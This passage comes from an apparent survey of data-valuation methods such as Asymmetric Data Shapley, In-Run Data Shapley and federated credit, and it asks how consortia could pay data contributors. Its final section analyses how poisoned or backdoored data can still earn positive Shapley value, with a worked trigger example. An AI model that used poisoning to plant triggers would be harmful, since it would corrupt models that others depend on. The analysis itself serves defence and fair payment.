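Zheng and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data:

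- 1,000 census records plus 600 artificial records of the rarer income class;
- 500 handwritten digits plus one rotated or shifted version of each;
- 100 handwritten characters plus 100 from a generative model.

They removed up to 30% of the synthetic examples from the full set, or added up to 30% to the originals, in order of value. Over ten runs, Asymmetric Data Shapley separated helpful from harmful synthetic examples better than Data Shapley, leave-one-out or random choice. The test suits the method because the originals always stay in the training set and the method scores each synthetic example by what it adds to them. The result is a good reason to use these values for filtering synthetic data, but it has little bearing on how much of the money the owners of the originals deserve.

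A simulated market using the digits addresses that question more directly. When a broker added one copy of every image, and then two, Data Shapley shifted more credit from the contributors to the broker each time. Under Asymmetric Data Shapley, the contributors' total stayed essentially the same, because the formula always gives the first group, here the contributors, the gain from its own data. The broker's copies earned a small positive amount because duplicating neighbours slightly changes the votes of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

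In one of two more experiments on training in rounds, 30 contributors with 120 digits each took part in five rounds of federated training, with six in each round. Half were noisy, meaning each of their labels had a 70% chance of being changed. Over 100 runs, choosing the three or four highest-valued contributors in each round produced more accurate models than choosing by leave-one-out or at random. The values were also better at identifying the noisy contributors.

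The other experiment fine-tuned four language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to predict product ratings. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer chose one of three data sets. Each set had 50 ratings, and 30%, 60% or 90% of them came from a noisy source. Over 15 runs, choosing by Asymmetric Data Shapley led to lower errors than choosing by leave-one-out or at random.

Neither experiment tests the effect of order between groups. The candidates in a round all belong to the same group, and within a group the method is the ordinary Shapley value computed from the current model. The leave-one-out scores also started from the current model. In the ratings experiment, the buyer could take only one data set, so the most relevant number was each data set's gain on its own. That gain has a third of the weight in the Shapley value and none in leave-one-out.

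### Duplicates and complements

Two small cases show when order-based credit favours the earlier contributor. In the first, two duplicate contributions are worth 1 each alone and still 1 together. In the second, two contributions complement each other, like a set of scans and the diagnoses needed to label them, so each is worth 0 alone but they are worth 1 together. The ordinary Shapley value gives each contributor one half in both cases.

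With duplicates, Asymmetric Data Shapley gives the earlier contributor $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)=1$ and the later one $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})=0$. With complements, it gives the earlier contributor 0 and the later one 1, so a hospital that supplied the scans first would receive nothing and whoever labelled them would receive everything. Using the method to reward early contributors would therefore leave some of them worse off.

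Real data usually falls between these cases. In the hospital example, three contributors reduced the squared error of a model from 100 to 1. Suppose each contributor forms a separate group. If they join in the order A, B, C, then A removes 51 units of error, B removes 13 and C removes 35, so A receives \$464 of the \$900. If they join in the order C, B, A, then C removes 19 units, B removes 80 and A removes none, so A receives nothing. The ordinary Shapley value gave A \$306.

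The same two cases show a mistake in the paper's axioms. Zheng and colleagues replace symmetry with Axiom 4.1, which applies when two sources make equal marginal contributions to every coalition that contains neither. As printed, the axiom requires equal values if the sources belong to the same group, and otherwise a value of 0 for the earlier source. Duplicates meet the condition because each adds 1 to the empty coalition. The axiom therefore gives the earlier duplicate 0, while the formula gives it 1.

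In fact no rule can satisfy the printed axioms. Consider three utilities for sources 1 and 2, with source 1 earlier:

- $u_1$ is 1 for any coalition that contains source 1. Source 2 changes nothing, so source 1 receives 1.
- $u_2$ is 1 for any coalition that contains source 2. Source 1 receives 0.
- $u_{12}$ is 1 only when both are present. By Axiom 4.1, source 1 receives 0.

The utility for duplicates is $u_1+u_2-u_{12}$, so linearity gives source 1 a value of $1+0-0=1$. But Axiom 4.1 gives source 1 a value of 0 when applied directly to the duplicates.

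The axiom becomes consistent with the formula if it covers only complements, meaning sources that add nothing to any coalition unless both are present. Zheng and colleagues probably intended this, because their proof relies on an older theorem about weighted Shapley values. The formula is sound, but anyone who cites the paper's uniqueness theorem to defend a division of credit should use the corrected axiom.

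Asymmetric Data Shapley works best when the consortium knows that one data set came from another. If two hospitals independently collect similar scans, the later one receives almost nothing even though it copied nobody. Joining dates don't show whether data was copied, so the consortium would need evidence of where the data came from, as it would to credit the first publisher of a fact.

### Copies of copies

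A sequence of groups cannot describe every history. Suppose one provider rotates an owner's images, and another copies some images from the owner and some from the rotated set. A rule that only puts the owner first still allows the copier to come before the provider of the rotated images.

Priority-Aware Shapley, from Lee and colleagues, accepts any network of such relations without loops. It averages over the orders in which every source comes before anything derived from it. Each contributor can also have a weight. Where the network doesn't fix the order, a contributor with a higher weight is more likely to come late. Lee and colleagues propose higher weights for data that is less trusted or carries more legal risk.

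A higher weight can lower or raise a contributor's credit. If two unrelated contributors have weights of 1 and 3, the ordering in which the one with weight 3 comes last makes up three quarters of the average. That contributor receives a quarter of the credit if their data are duplicates, but three quarters if they are complements. Lee and colleagues consider this a merit, since data that complements the rest keeps its value even when it comes late. A consortium therefore cannot use the weights as simple penalties.

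In the main experiment, eight providers each supplied 100 training images. One owned the originals, one altered them, four used generative models, one copied from the first two, and one did the same but scrambled the labels. On handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit, and a rule with only two layers, originals and everything else, still gave the copier a positive value. With the full network, the copier's value could turn negative.

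People may disagree about how to draw the network. Lee and colleagues tested how much such disagreements affect the values of 12 input features in an income model. Adding or removing a single relation usually changed the values by less than 5%, but a few relations changed them much more. A consortium could repeat this test on contributors to learn which claims of copying to investigate before it pays.

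### Rewarding early joining directly

Chen and colleagues start from a list of conditions that a reward should meet.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| F1 | No reward is negative. |
| F2 | Each contributor receives at least what their data is worth alone. |
| F3 | Two who join at the same time and add equally to every coalition receive equal rewards. |
| F4 | Of two who join at the same time, one who adds more to some coalition and less to none receives more. |
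| F5 | Anyone who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing, however early they join. |
| F6 | If every coalition that lacks either of two contributors is worthless, those two receive equal rewards, whenever they join. |
| F7 | Joining earlier never lowers a contributor's reward. |
| F8 | Joining earlier raises the reward of anyone whose data, combined with that of some earlier contributors, is worth more than the two parts separately. |

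F6 protects late but essential data. It also rules out the result that Asymmetric Data Shapley gives for complements.

The simplest way to reward early joining would be to divide each Shapley value by the joining time plus one. Suppose two contributors join at times 4 and 0, and their datasets are worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together. Both have a Shapley value of 0.5, so the late contributor would receive $0.5/5=0.1$. This is less than the 0.2 their data is worth alone, which breaks F2. If neither dataset were worth anything alone, the rewards would still be 0.1 and 0.5, which breaks F6.

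Chen and colleagues propose two schemes that meet all eight conditions. One divides the project into time intervals and treats each as a separate game:

$$r_i = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T} w_\tau\,\phi_i^{(\tau)}, \qquad w_\tau = \frac{\beta^\tau}{\sum_{s=0}^{T}\beta^s}$$

Here $\phi_i^{(\tau)}$ is $i$'s Shapley value among the contributors present in interval $\tau$, or the worth of $i$'s data alone if $i$ has not joined yet. A smaller $\beta$ puts more weight on the early intervals.

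Suppose three contributors have equally useful data. One contributor's data is worth 1 alone, any two contributors' data is worth 4 together, and all three contributors' data is worth 9. Two contributors join at time 0 and one joins at time 1, and the two intervals have equal weight.

| | Interval 0 | Interval 1 | Reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each early contributor | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
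| Late contributor | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The late contributor receives less than the others, as intended. But the early contributors also receive less than they would have if everyone had joined at once, and the rewards add up to 7 instead of 9.

The missing 2 units matter little if the rewards are models, because giving one contributor a copy takes nothing from the others. Chen and colleagues multiply all the rewards by the same factor, here 3, and give each contributor a model of the resulting value. The three would receive models worth 7.5, 7.5 and 6, where the best possible model is worth 9. If the rewards are money, somebody has to decide who keeps the missing 2. Scaling the original rewards so that they total 9 would give payments of 3.21, 3.21 and 2.57. But the factor this requires, 9/7, depends on the joining times, so the proof of F7 and F8 no longer applies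 to the payments.

The other scheme changes the utility. It splits each coalition's worth into what each member's data is worth alone and what each larger combination adds beyond the smaller ones inside it. In the example, each contributor's data is worth 1 alone, each pair adds 2, and all three together add nothing further. The scheme multiplies the extra worth of each larger combination by $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $t$ is the joining time of its latest member, and uses the Shapley values of the new utility as the rewards. With $\gamma=0.69$, the extra worth of any pair that includes the late contributor is halved, and the rewards are again 2.5, 2.5 and 2.

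Neither scheme gives the earlier of two equal contributors a larger reward. In the example with joining times 4 and 0, the interval scheme with equal weights gives both $(4\times0.2+0.5)/5=0.26$. The early contributor is alone for the first four intervals, so the scheme credits both contributors with only the value of their own data until the late one joins. This meets the conditions, because F7 and F8 compare a contributor's reward only with what the same contributor would have received by joining at another time. The scheme gives the late contributor a reason to join sooner, but it does not reward the early one for the risk of joining first.

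The guarantees also require that two non-overlapping coalitions are worth at least as much together as apart, which is false for duplicates. If one duplicate joins at time 0 and the other at time 1, the interval scheme gives each 0.75. The total of 1.5 exceeds the 1 they produce together, and the original gets no more than the copy. For data with diminishing returns, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring a coalition by how much the full set would lose without it. This leaves the ordinary Shapley values unchanged but makes duplicates complements, because nothing is lost until both are removed. F6 then requires equal rewards for the original and the copy.

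In the experiments, one contributor joined at progressively later times while two others joined at the start. On a synthetic regression task, the late joiner's data was worth 10.6 alone, and the others' data was worth 9.4 and 5.5. With moderate settings, the late joiner received less than the contributor with 9.4 if it joined at time 3 or later. With a stronger emphasis on time, this happened from time 2. The late joiner always received more than the contributor with 5.5. These results illustrate the theorems, but no one has tested whether real hospitals would share data sooner under such a scheme.

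### Paying contributors as they arrive

Chen and colleagues assume that everyone waits until the end for payment. A project that pays as it goes has to divide each gain before it knows who else will join. The obvious rule, paying each newcomer for the fall in squared error on arrival, can reward waiting. In the hospital example, if the order is A, C, B, A removes 51 units of squared error and receives \$464. If A waited until C had joined, A would remove 72 units and receive \$655.

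Game theorists have studied this problem since 2024, when Yaoxin Ge and others introduced a model of it. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) sets out three properties from that work that a sharing rule should have. No later arrival should reduce anyone's share. Nobody should gain by joining later while the others keep their order. The rule should also be Shapley-fair, meaning that a contributor's average share over all arrival orders equals their Shapley value.

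The 2024 work proved that for some utilities no rule has all three. In one such case, A supplies expert labels, and B and C each supply enough scans to train on. Any coalition that includes A and at least one of B or C is worth 1, and all other coalitions are worth 0. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

1. When A and B have arrived, they must divide the full value of 1 between them without knowing whether C will come. Shapley-fairness for these two requires that A's shares in the orders A, B and B, A add up to 1. Since A must not gain by waiting, A receives at most half in the order B, A.
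2. If C then arrives, nothing changes, because there is no new gain and nobody can lose what they have. The same holds with B and C exchanged. The four orders in which A comes first or second therefore give A a total of 2.
3. To average 2/3 over six orders, A needs a total of 4. A must therefore receive everything in both orders where A comes last.
4. If B arrives first, A now gets at most half by joining second and everything by waiting for C. The rule rewards waiting after all.

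Any two of the properties are compatible. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) compares many rules, including the following three, for utilities that never fall when data is added.

| Rule | Nobody loses what they have | Waiting never pays | Shapley-fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each newcomer the gain on arrival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recompute the Shapley values at each arrival | No | Yes | Yes |
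| Split each gain equally among all present | Yes | Yes | No |

The conflict therefore disappears if the consortium holds the money until the end and pays the ordinary Shapley values. The joining order then has no effect on payments, so contributors gain nothing by waiting, but they aren't rewarded for joining early either.

For projects that cannot hold back payment, Aziz and colleagues give up Shapley-fairness. Their rules divide each gain among a smaller set of contributors. To choose this set, they go through the contributors from the latest arrival to the earliest and leave out anyone who is not needed. Earlier members of the set receive at least as large a fraction as later ones. A newcomer who adds value always receives something immediately, and so does every earlier contributor without whom the project would lose value. The number of coalitions to evaluate grows only with the square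 of the number of contributors, so twenty contributors would need hundreds of evaluations instead of a million.

Ge and colleagues keep Shapley-fairness and consider only utilities of 0 or 1 for which a rule with all three properties exists. An earlier rule from the 2024 work gives the whole reward to the first person whose data is essential when the value appears. This rewards early arrival, but a later contributor who is just as essential receives nothing and may not bother to join.

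Their replacement, Egalitarian Value-Sharing, divides the value among all the essential contributors. Simple equal shares could reward a contributor for waiting. Suppose a model needs data from A, from B and from either C or D. If they arrive in the order C, A, B, D, equal sharing gives C, A and B a third each. If B waits until D has arrived, C is no longer essential, and B's share rises to a half. In that case, Egalitarian Value-Sharing still gives B a third and gives A the other two thirds.

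The rules differ most clearly on duplicates and complements. In the interval scheme, the contributors join at times 0 and 1, and the intervals have equal weight.

| Rule | Duplicates: earlier, later | Complements: earlier, later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Asymmetric Data Shapley | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Pay the first essential contributor | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Egalitarian Value-Sharing | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
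| Interval scheme | ¾, ¾ | ¼, ¼ |

Egalitarian Value-Sharing has the most appealing results, since it favours originals over copies without penalising either of two contributors who need each other. But the theory starts from utilities that are either 0 or 1, whereas model accuracy usually lies in between. The theory extends to other utilities by splitting them into pieces worth 0 or 1, as long as adding data never lowers the utility, which noisy or mislabelled data often does.

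The conflict is also specific to dividing gains. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* that a rule with all three properties always exists for dividing a cost that never falls as more people join. A consortium could use such a rule to share the cost of a labelling service, even if no such rule exists for dividing its revenue.

The simplest approach for most consortia is probably to treat copying and risk separately. If records show that one data set came from another, the originals can go first in the average. To reward early risk, the consortium can set aside a fixed bonus before anyone joins. In the hospital example, it might reserve \$90 of the \$900 for those who join by a certain date and divide the other \$810 by the ordinary Shapley values for squared error. If A and B meet the deadline and C does not, they receive \$320, \$292 and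 \$288. C receives \$32 less than it would have without the bonus, and the payments still add up to \$900.

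## Valuing data along the training run that took place

Retraining on every coalition mostly produces models that nobody will ever use. Even retraining on the full set gives a different model each time, because a new random seed changes the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Shapley values from retraining therefore estimate what data adds to a learning algorithm on average, as Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. These values can't distinguish between two models trained on the same data with the same algorithm, even if the consortium sells only one of them.

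That average also doesn't show when the model used each example. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network on a list of animals and plants and their features. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. The dog example helped it learn about sparrows in the first stage, because both are animals, and hurt in the second. Retraining without the dog showed the same pattern. Removing examples for only a short part of the run did the most damage at the stage where their measure of influence peaked.

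### The value of one update

Neural networks learn in small steps. At step $t$ the training program takes a batch $B_t$ of examples and computes the gradient of the loss for each, which is the direction of change in the parameters $w_t$ that would raise that loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance, set by the learning rate $\eta_t$, in the opposite direction.

In-Run Data Shapley, the method that Wang, Mittal and colleagues propose, treats each step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a subset $S$ is the fall in loss on a validation example $z_{\text{val}}$ if only $S$ had taken part in that step:

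$$v_t(S)=\ell(w_t,z_{\text{val}})-\ell\Big(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,z),\;z_{\text{val}}\Big)$$

The paper's formulas have the opposite sign, which makes the values of helpful examples negative.

Because each step is small, a straight line approximates the loss well. On a straight line, an example adds the same amount whichever other examples are in $S$, so there is nothing left to average. Write $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at $w_t$, and $g_{\text{val}}$ for the gradient of the validation loss. The Shapley value of $z$ for the step is

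$$\phi_z^{(t)}\approx\eta_t\,(g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z)$$

An example receives credit when its gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient, because a step that lowers the loss on the example then also lowers the validation loss.

The second-order version also accounts for curvature. It subtracts

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H_t^{\text{val}}\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j$$

where $H_t^{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the validation loss. This correction is large when the rest of the batch pushes the parameters the same way, so duplicates in one batch share their credit. On the language model GPT-2, the first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in loss, and the second-order one within 4%.

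An example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values at each step, counting zero for steps whose batch did not include it. By linearity, this sum is the Shapley value for the utility $\sum_t v_t$, and the exact values add up to the total fall in validation loss. The second-order formula is also convenient for payment. Because it contains only pairwise interactions, adding up the values of a hospital's records gives the same result as treating the hospital as one player, which is not true of Shapley values in general.

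### One example used twice

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, and the training example and the validation case both have the loss $(w-1)^2/2$. Training starts at $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses the example twice. The gradient is $w-1$, so the first step moves $w$ to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. The validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.031.

The first-order credit is $0.5\times(-1)^2=0.5$ for the first use and $0.5\times(-0.5)^2=0.125$ for the second. The loss actually falls by 0.375 and 0.094. The first-order values add up to 0.625, more than the starting loss. The second-order correction subtracts 0.125 and 0.031, making both values exact because this loss is quadratic.

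Suppose hospital A owns the example and hospital B owns an identical one. If the program uses A's first, A gets 80% of the credit. If it uses both in the same step, the model reaches $w=1$ and the hospitals get equal credit, 0.25 each. The difference comes only from how the program shuffled the data. With thousands of records per hospital, such differences should mostly average out, but two contributors with a handful of records each could receive very different amounts of credit for the same data.

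Each step in $\sum_t v_t(S)$ starts from parameters that everyone's data helped to produce, so the sum isn't quite the change in loss over a run that used only $S$, which is how Wang, Mittal and colleagues interpret it. In the example, the second use alone has a utility of 0.094, but a run that skipped the first use and kept the second would have lowered the loss by 0.375. In-Run Data Shapley avoids most of the hypothetical training runs but still relies on hypothetical single steps.

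### From GPT-2 to the Adam optimiser

The method is fast because it avoids computing a separate gradient for each example. In a standard network layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and an error signal. The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals, and ordinary training already computes the inputs and error signals. First-order values took hardly any extra time, and second-order values roughly doubled the training time.

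The main experiments, from 2024, used the smallest GPT-2 model and the Pile, a large collection of text. In one experiment, GPT-4 rewrote training texts, and the method ranked about 320,000 training texts by their value for the rewritten versions. After heavy paraphrasing, the original ranked about 32nd on average. When the new text shared only the topic, the original ranked about 142nd, while ranking by word overlap placed it about 20,900th. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that some owners of training texts deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their text. The ranks support the claim that such texts contribute, but the owner of a text ranked 142nd could still be due only a tiny share of the royalties.

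In another experiment, about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. A model retrained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The values also changed during training. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages had positive value in the first few steps, then negative value, and later almost none.

These experiments used formulas for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update rule described above. Most current models use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update using running averages of past gradients and their squares. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam. When compared with the changes in loss from actually taking single Adam steps, the SGD formula's scores had a correlation of 0.84 and the Adam version's had one above 0.99. Training with the Adam version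 ran at about 95% of normal speed.

Scores from separate SGD and Adam runs had a correlation of only 0.11, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the optimiser. But much of the disagreement may come from comparing separate runs, since later work found almost no agreement even between runs that differed only in details such as the seed. The 0.84 is better evidence of the error from using the SGD formula on an Adam run. In a test on sentiment classification, removing the lowest-valued 10% of the training data gave 88.8% accuracy, against 87.0% for random removal. When 20% and 30% were removed, the advantage was about three and seven of the 872 test sentences, respectively.

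### Effects on later steps

Adding up the steps leaves out what an example does to the steps after it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measure this with trajectory-specific leave-one-out. It removes an example from one step $s$, replays the rest of the run with the same batches, and records the rise in the final validation loss. To avoid rerunning training for every example, they approximate the rise by

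$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(w_T,z_{\text{val}})^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}\left(I-\eta_k H_k^{\text{train}}\right)\right]\nabla\ell(w_s,z)$$

Here $w_T$ is the final model and $H_k^{\text{train}}$ is the Hessian of the training loss at step $k$. Each factor in the product describes how one later step shrinks, stretches or turns the change the example made to the parameters.

In the one-parameter case, removing either use raises the final loss from 0.031 to 0.125, so each use is worth 0.094. The first use loses most of its credit because, without it, the second would have reduced the loss by more. The approximation gives 0.063 for each, a third too low, but removing half of all training is a much bigger change than the formula is meant for.

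| Method | First use | Second use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Shapley value over replayed runs | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.469 |

The method in the last row removes each possible subset of the two uses and replays the run. It accounts for later steps and still divides the whole gain, but with more than a few contributors it needs as many runs as ordinary Data Shapley. Like ordinary leave-one-out, trajectory-specific leave-one-out leaves most of the gain uncredited when data overlaps.

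Wang, Song and colleagues tested their approximation on a small network for handwritten digits. Its estimates had a high rank correlation with the actual effects of removing an example, whether they removed it from the last pass through the data or from every pass. The correlation was very weak for influence functions, an older method that uses only the final model.

They then applied it to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. Data from a brief period at the start had the most influence on the final model. Influence was then low for a long stretch and rose again towards the end. Later examples, especially similar ones, had replaced much of what the model learned during the low stretch. Choosing training data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. The result is less welcome for payment, because whoever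 sets the order of training also shifts credit between contributors.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate the final loss through every update of the run. This gives exact first-order effects, but for a single test case it takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many test cases at once.

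Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, compared MAGIC's predictions with actual retraining. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters to do arithmetic, removed sets of training data and measured the rank correlation between predicted and observed changes in loss. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps on the larger model. It was near zero for predictions from a single gradient dot product at the start of the window, which ignores the updates during the window.

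The calculation overflowed over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps because the running derivative grew by at least 0.4% per step, which multiplied it by more than $10^{50}$ in total. Limiting the derivative's size kept the numbers finite, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 12 removed sets for each of two seeds.

Rankings of individual blocks of text also did not carry over to other runs, with correlations of at most 0.09, but patterns for whole types of data, such as worked examples or computer code, did. Credit for a whole hospital may therefore be steadier across runs than credit for single records, although Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested types of text, not contributors.

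### Credit in federated training

In each round of federated learning, a coordinator sends the current model to some of the participants and combines the updates from their local training. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, had already divided credit along a single run here, with rounds in place of steps. If $I_t$ is the set of participants in round $t$, the federated Shapley value of participant $i$ in that round is

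$$s_t(i)=\frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{S\subseteq I_t\setminus\{i\}}\binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(I_{1:t-1}+(S\cup\{i\}))-v(I_{1:t-1}+S)\right]$$

The notation $I_{1:t-1}+S$ means that the model trains on all the earlier rounds, in order, and then on the data of $S$. Participants who don't take part in a round get zero for it, and the values for each round add up to that round's improvement. A participant's total value is the sum of its values over all rounds. The formula is much like Asymmetric Data Shapley with rounds as groups, except that the same participant can appear in several rounds.

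The coordinator already has the updates, so it can score every combination of them without asking anyone to train again. But a participant's credit depends on which rounds it happens to be selected for. Suppose two hospitals hold identical data and are selected for different rounds, each with four other participants, and all five participants in each round contribute equally. If the first hospital's round raises accuracy by 10 points and the second's by 1, the first hospital is credited with 2 points and the second with 0.2.

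*Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also counts an example's effect on later rounds. A "drop" term measures how an example changes the validation loss during local training, weighted by its owner's share of the data. A "ripple" term tracks the resulting change in the model through later rounds, using a product of matrices like the one for trajectory-specific leave-one-out. To save time, the server keeps only the 20 directions in which each round's loss curves most.

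On two image data sets, 100 rounds with Ripple Shapley took 985 seconds, about twice as long as plain training. Three other Shapley-based methods took 4.6 to 62 times as long as Ripple Shapley. Most ripple terms stopped changing after about 20 rounds, so the calculation can stop there.

Zeng and colleagues gave participants with higher values more weight in training and checked whether this made the model more robust to corrupted data. The model usually did as well as or better than the alternatives, and with one kind of label noise its accuracy was over 10% higher on average. They did not compare their values with true Shapley values. Their results are good evidence that the values help with training, but weaker evidence that they divide money correctly.

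The ripple formula also adds up the effect on the loss after each later round. If an example keeps the loss 0.01 lower in 19 later rounds, it receives 0.19, although the final model is only 0.01 better. Data from the last round receives no ripple credit. Part of the higher value of early data therefore comes from counting a lasting effect many times. Zeng and colleagues compare this higher value to the advantage of entering a market first. Their payouts divide a fixed budget in proportion to the values, which preserves the advantage of early data.

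Some federated systems have no central server, and participants exchange models directly. In *TRIP-Shapley*, Anada, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) compute a Shapley value for each exchange and pass the credit along with the same weights that participants use to average their models. This needed up to 45.8 times less communication than a method that traces the effects in detail. The rankings agreed less well with ordinary Shapley values in some tests with 25 participants.

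### Measuring progress without a validation set

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LiveVal*, measure movement through the space of parameters. In the basic version, the reference point is the final model. If $d$ is the distance to that point before a step and $u$ is the distance left after a step with one example alone, the example's value is

$$\frac{d-u}{d+u}$$

Dividing by $d+u$ prevents later examples from scoring less just because updates shrink as training goes on. The full method updates its reference points during training. Xu and colleagues report a 180-fold speedup over traditional methods.

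In the one-parameter case, the final model is at 0.75. The first use cuts the distance from 0.75 to 0.25 and scores 0.5, and the second cuts it from 0.25 to 0 and scores 1. LiveVal therefore gives the first use half as much credit as the second, whereas In-Run Data Shapley gave it four times as much. LiveVal scores are not Shapley values and do not add up to the model's improvement. They also reward movement towards the final model even if that model is bad, so they seem better suited to monitoring training than to dividing money.

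The methods differ in what a consortium has to prepare before training starts.

| Method | What to prepare or save | Can test cases arrive after training? |
|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley | A validation set and access to the gradients at every step | Only approximately, from saved checkpoints |
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out | Compressed gradients for every example at every step | Yes |
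| MAGIC | A run that it can replay exactly | Yes, at the cost of several trainings each |
| Federated Shapley value | Updates from each round and a validation set | Yes, if the coordinator saves the updates |
| Ripple Shapley | Validation examples and a summary of each round's curvature | Not as designed |
| LiveVal | Saved parameters and a reference point | It uses none |

People are most likely to overlook the requirement for a validation set during training. *DRIVE* (2026), a fine-tuning method for settings without one, rules out one-run contribution scores for this reason. A consortium also has to settle the weights for different fields before training, or compute a separate set of values for each field during the run and combine them later.

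The gradient methods also restrict the choice of metric. They use a loss because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Tamine and colleagues found that Shapley rankings by accuracy and by log-loss can disagree badly, so a consortium that has agreed to pay for accuracy should not assume that In-Run Data Shapley measures contributions to it.

### When the model affects which data arrives next

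Replaying a run without an example assumes that the later data would have been the same. This is false when a model helps to generate or choose its own training data, as in reinforcement learning and some later stages of language model training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes the replay effect, where the later data stays fixed, from the interventional effect, where the changed model collects new data.

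Suppose a consortium's model chooses which new scans doctors should label. Hospital A's records teach it the signs of a rare disease, so it chooses more scans of that disease. Replaying the run without A's records, but with all the same scans, might raise accuracy by 1 point. This replay misses part of the records' effect, because without A's records the doctors would have labelled different scans. If the extra scans of the disease raised accuracy by 5 points, A's records raised it by 4 overall.

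Rege shows that the interventional effect equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in later data. More replays can't supply that correction. Even if we knew how likely each possible future was in the original run, and the replay effect in each, we would not know how likely those futures would be with a changed model.

The logged data can be enough if the model affects later data only through choices whose probabilities are known. If the original model chose a scan with probability 0.2 and the changed model would choose it with probability 0.4, the analyst can count that outcome twice. This works only if the original model had some chance of making every choice the changed model might make. The consortium therefore needs to record the probabilities as training proceeds and leave some choices to chance, because if the model always picks the scan it ranks highest, the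 log contains no evidence about the others.

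## Checking whether harmful samples earn positive values

If the utility is training loss, as in the example from Zahn and colleagues, a poisoned sample can receive a positive value, and a mislabeled sample may even receive a higher value than a correctly labeled one.

If a healthy patient's scan is mislabelled as diseased, a model trained without it would probably classify the patient as healthy, which disagrees with the recorded label. A flexible model trained with the scan can memorise that label. By linearity, the scan's value on training accuracy is the sum of its values on all training cases, including its own. It earns credit on its own case because the label is wrong. A correctly labelled scan earns less on its own case, since other patients' scans already teach the model to classify it correctly. The mislabelled scan loses credit wherever it misleads the model about other patients,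 but a memorised mistake may mislead the model about very few.

Data Shapley normally avoids this problem by scoring the model on held-out cases. Ghorbani and Zou used 1,000 separate examples in each of their tests with mislabelled data. But holding cases out helps only if their labels are right. Suppose one contributor supplies 60% of the cases of a rare disease and mislabels them all. If a random tenth of the pooled data is held out, about 60% of its cases of that disease will be mislabelled too. A model that repeats the mistake will then score about 60% on that disease, while a correct model will score about 40%. Someone independent of the contributors should therefore check the held-out labels.

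Zahn and colleagues do not test their claim. They compare their method with uniform weights and with Krum, a defence against training updates that are far from the others, but not with Shapley values. Their wine data set is small enough that they could have estimated Shapley values for it by sampling. All their attacks change labels, and some also make the samples look more ordinary. The researchers acknowledge that backdoors may behave differently.

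### Harm that the utility leaves out

Even with clean held-out cases, contributors lose nothing for harm that those cases don't reveal. Let $u$ be accuracy on clean inputs, and let $h$ be the change in accuracy when someone adds a trigger to the same inputs. If a point of $h$ counts $\lambda$ times as much as a point of $u$, linearity gives

$$\phi_i(u+\lambda h)=\phi_i(u)+\lambda\,\phi_i(h)$$

A consortium that pays by clean accuracy alone has set $\lambda$ to 0, so the second term vanishes however large the damage.

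Here is an example with an honest contributor H and a poisoner P.

| Trained on data from | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 60% |
| H | 90% | 90% |
| P | 80% | 0% |
| H and P | 96% | 16% |

On clean inputs, H adds 30 points when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 23. P adds 20 and 6 in the same positions, so its value is 13. The trigger subtracts 80 points whenever P's data is included and nothing otherwise, so P's harm value is −80 and H's is 0. P's total is $13-80\lambda$, which stays positive until $\lambda$ reaches 0.1625.

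| $\lambda$ | H's value | P's value | Utility with both | Utility with H alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 13 | 36 | 30 |
| 0.075 | 23 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 5 | 28 | 30 |
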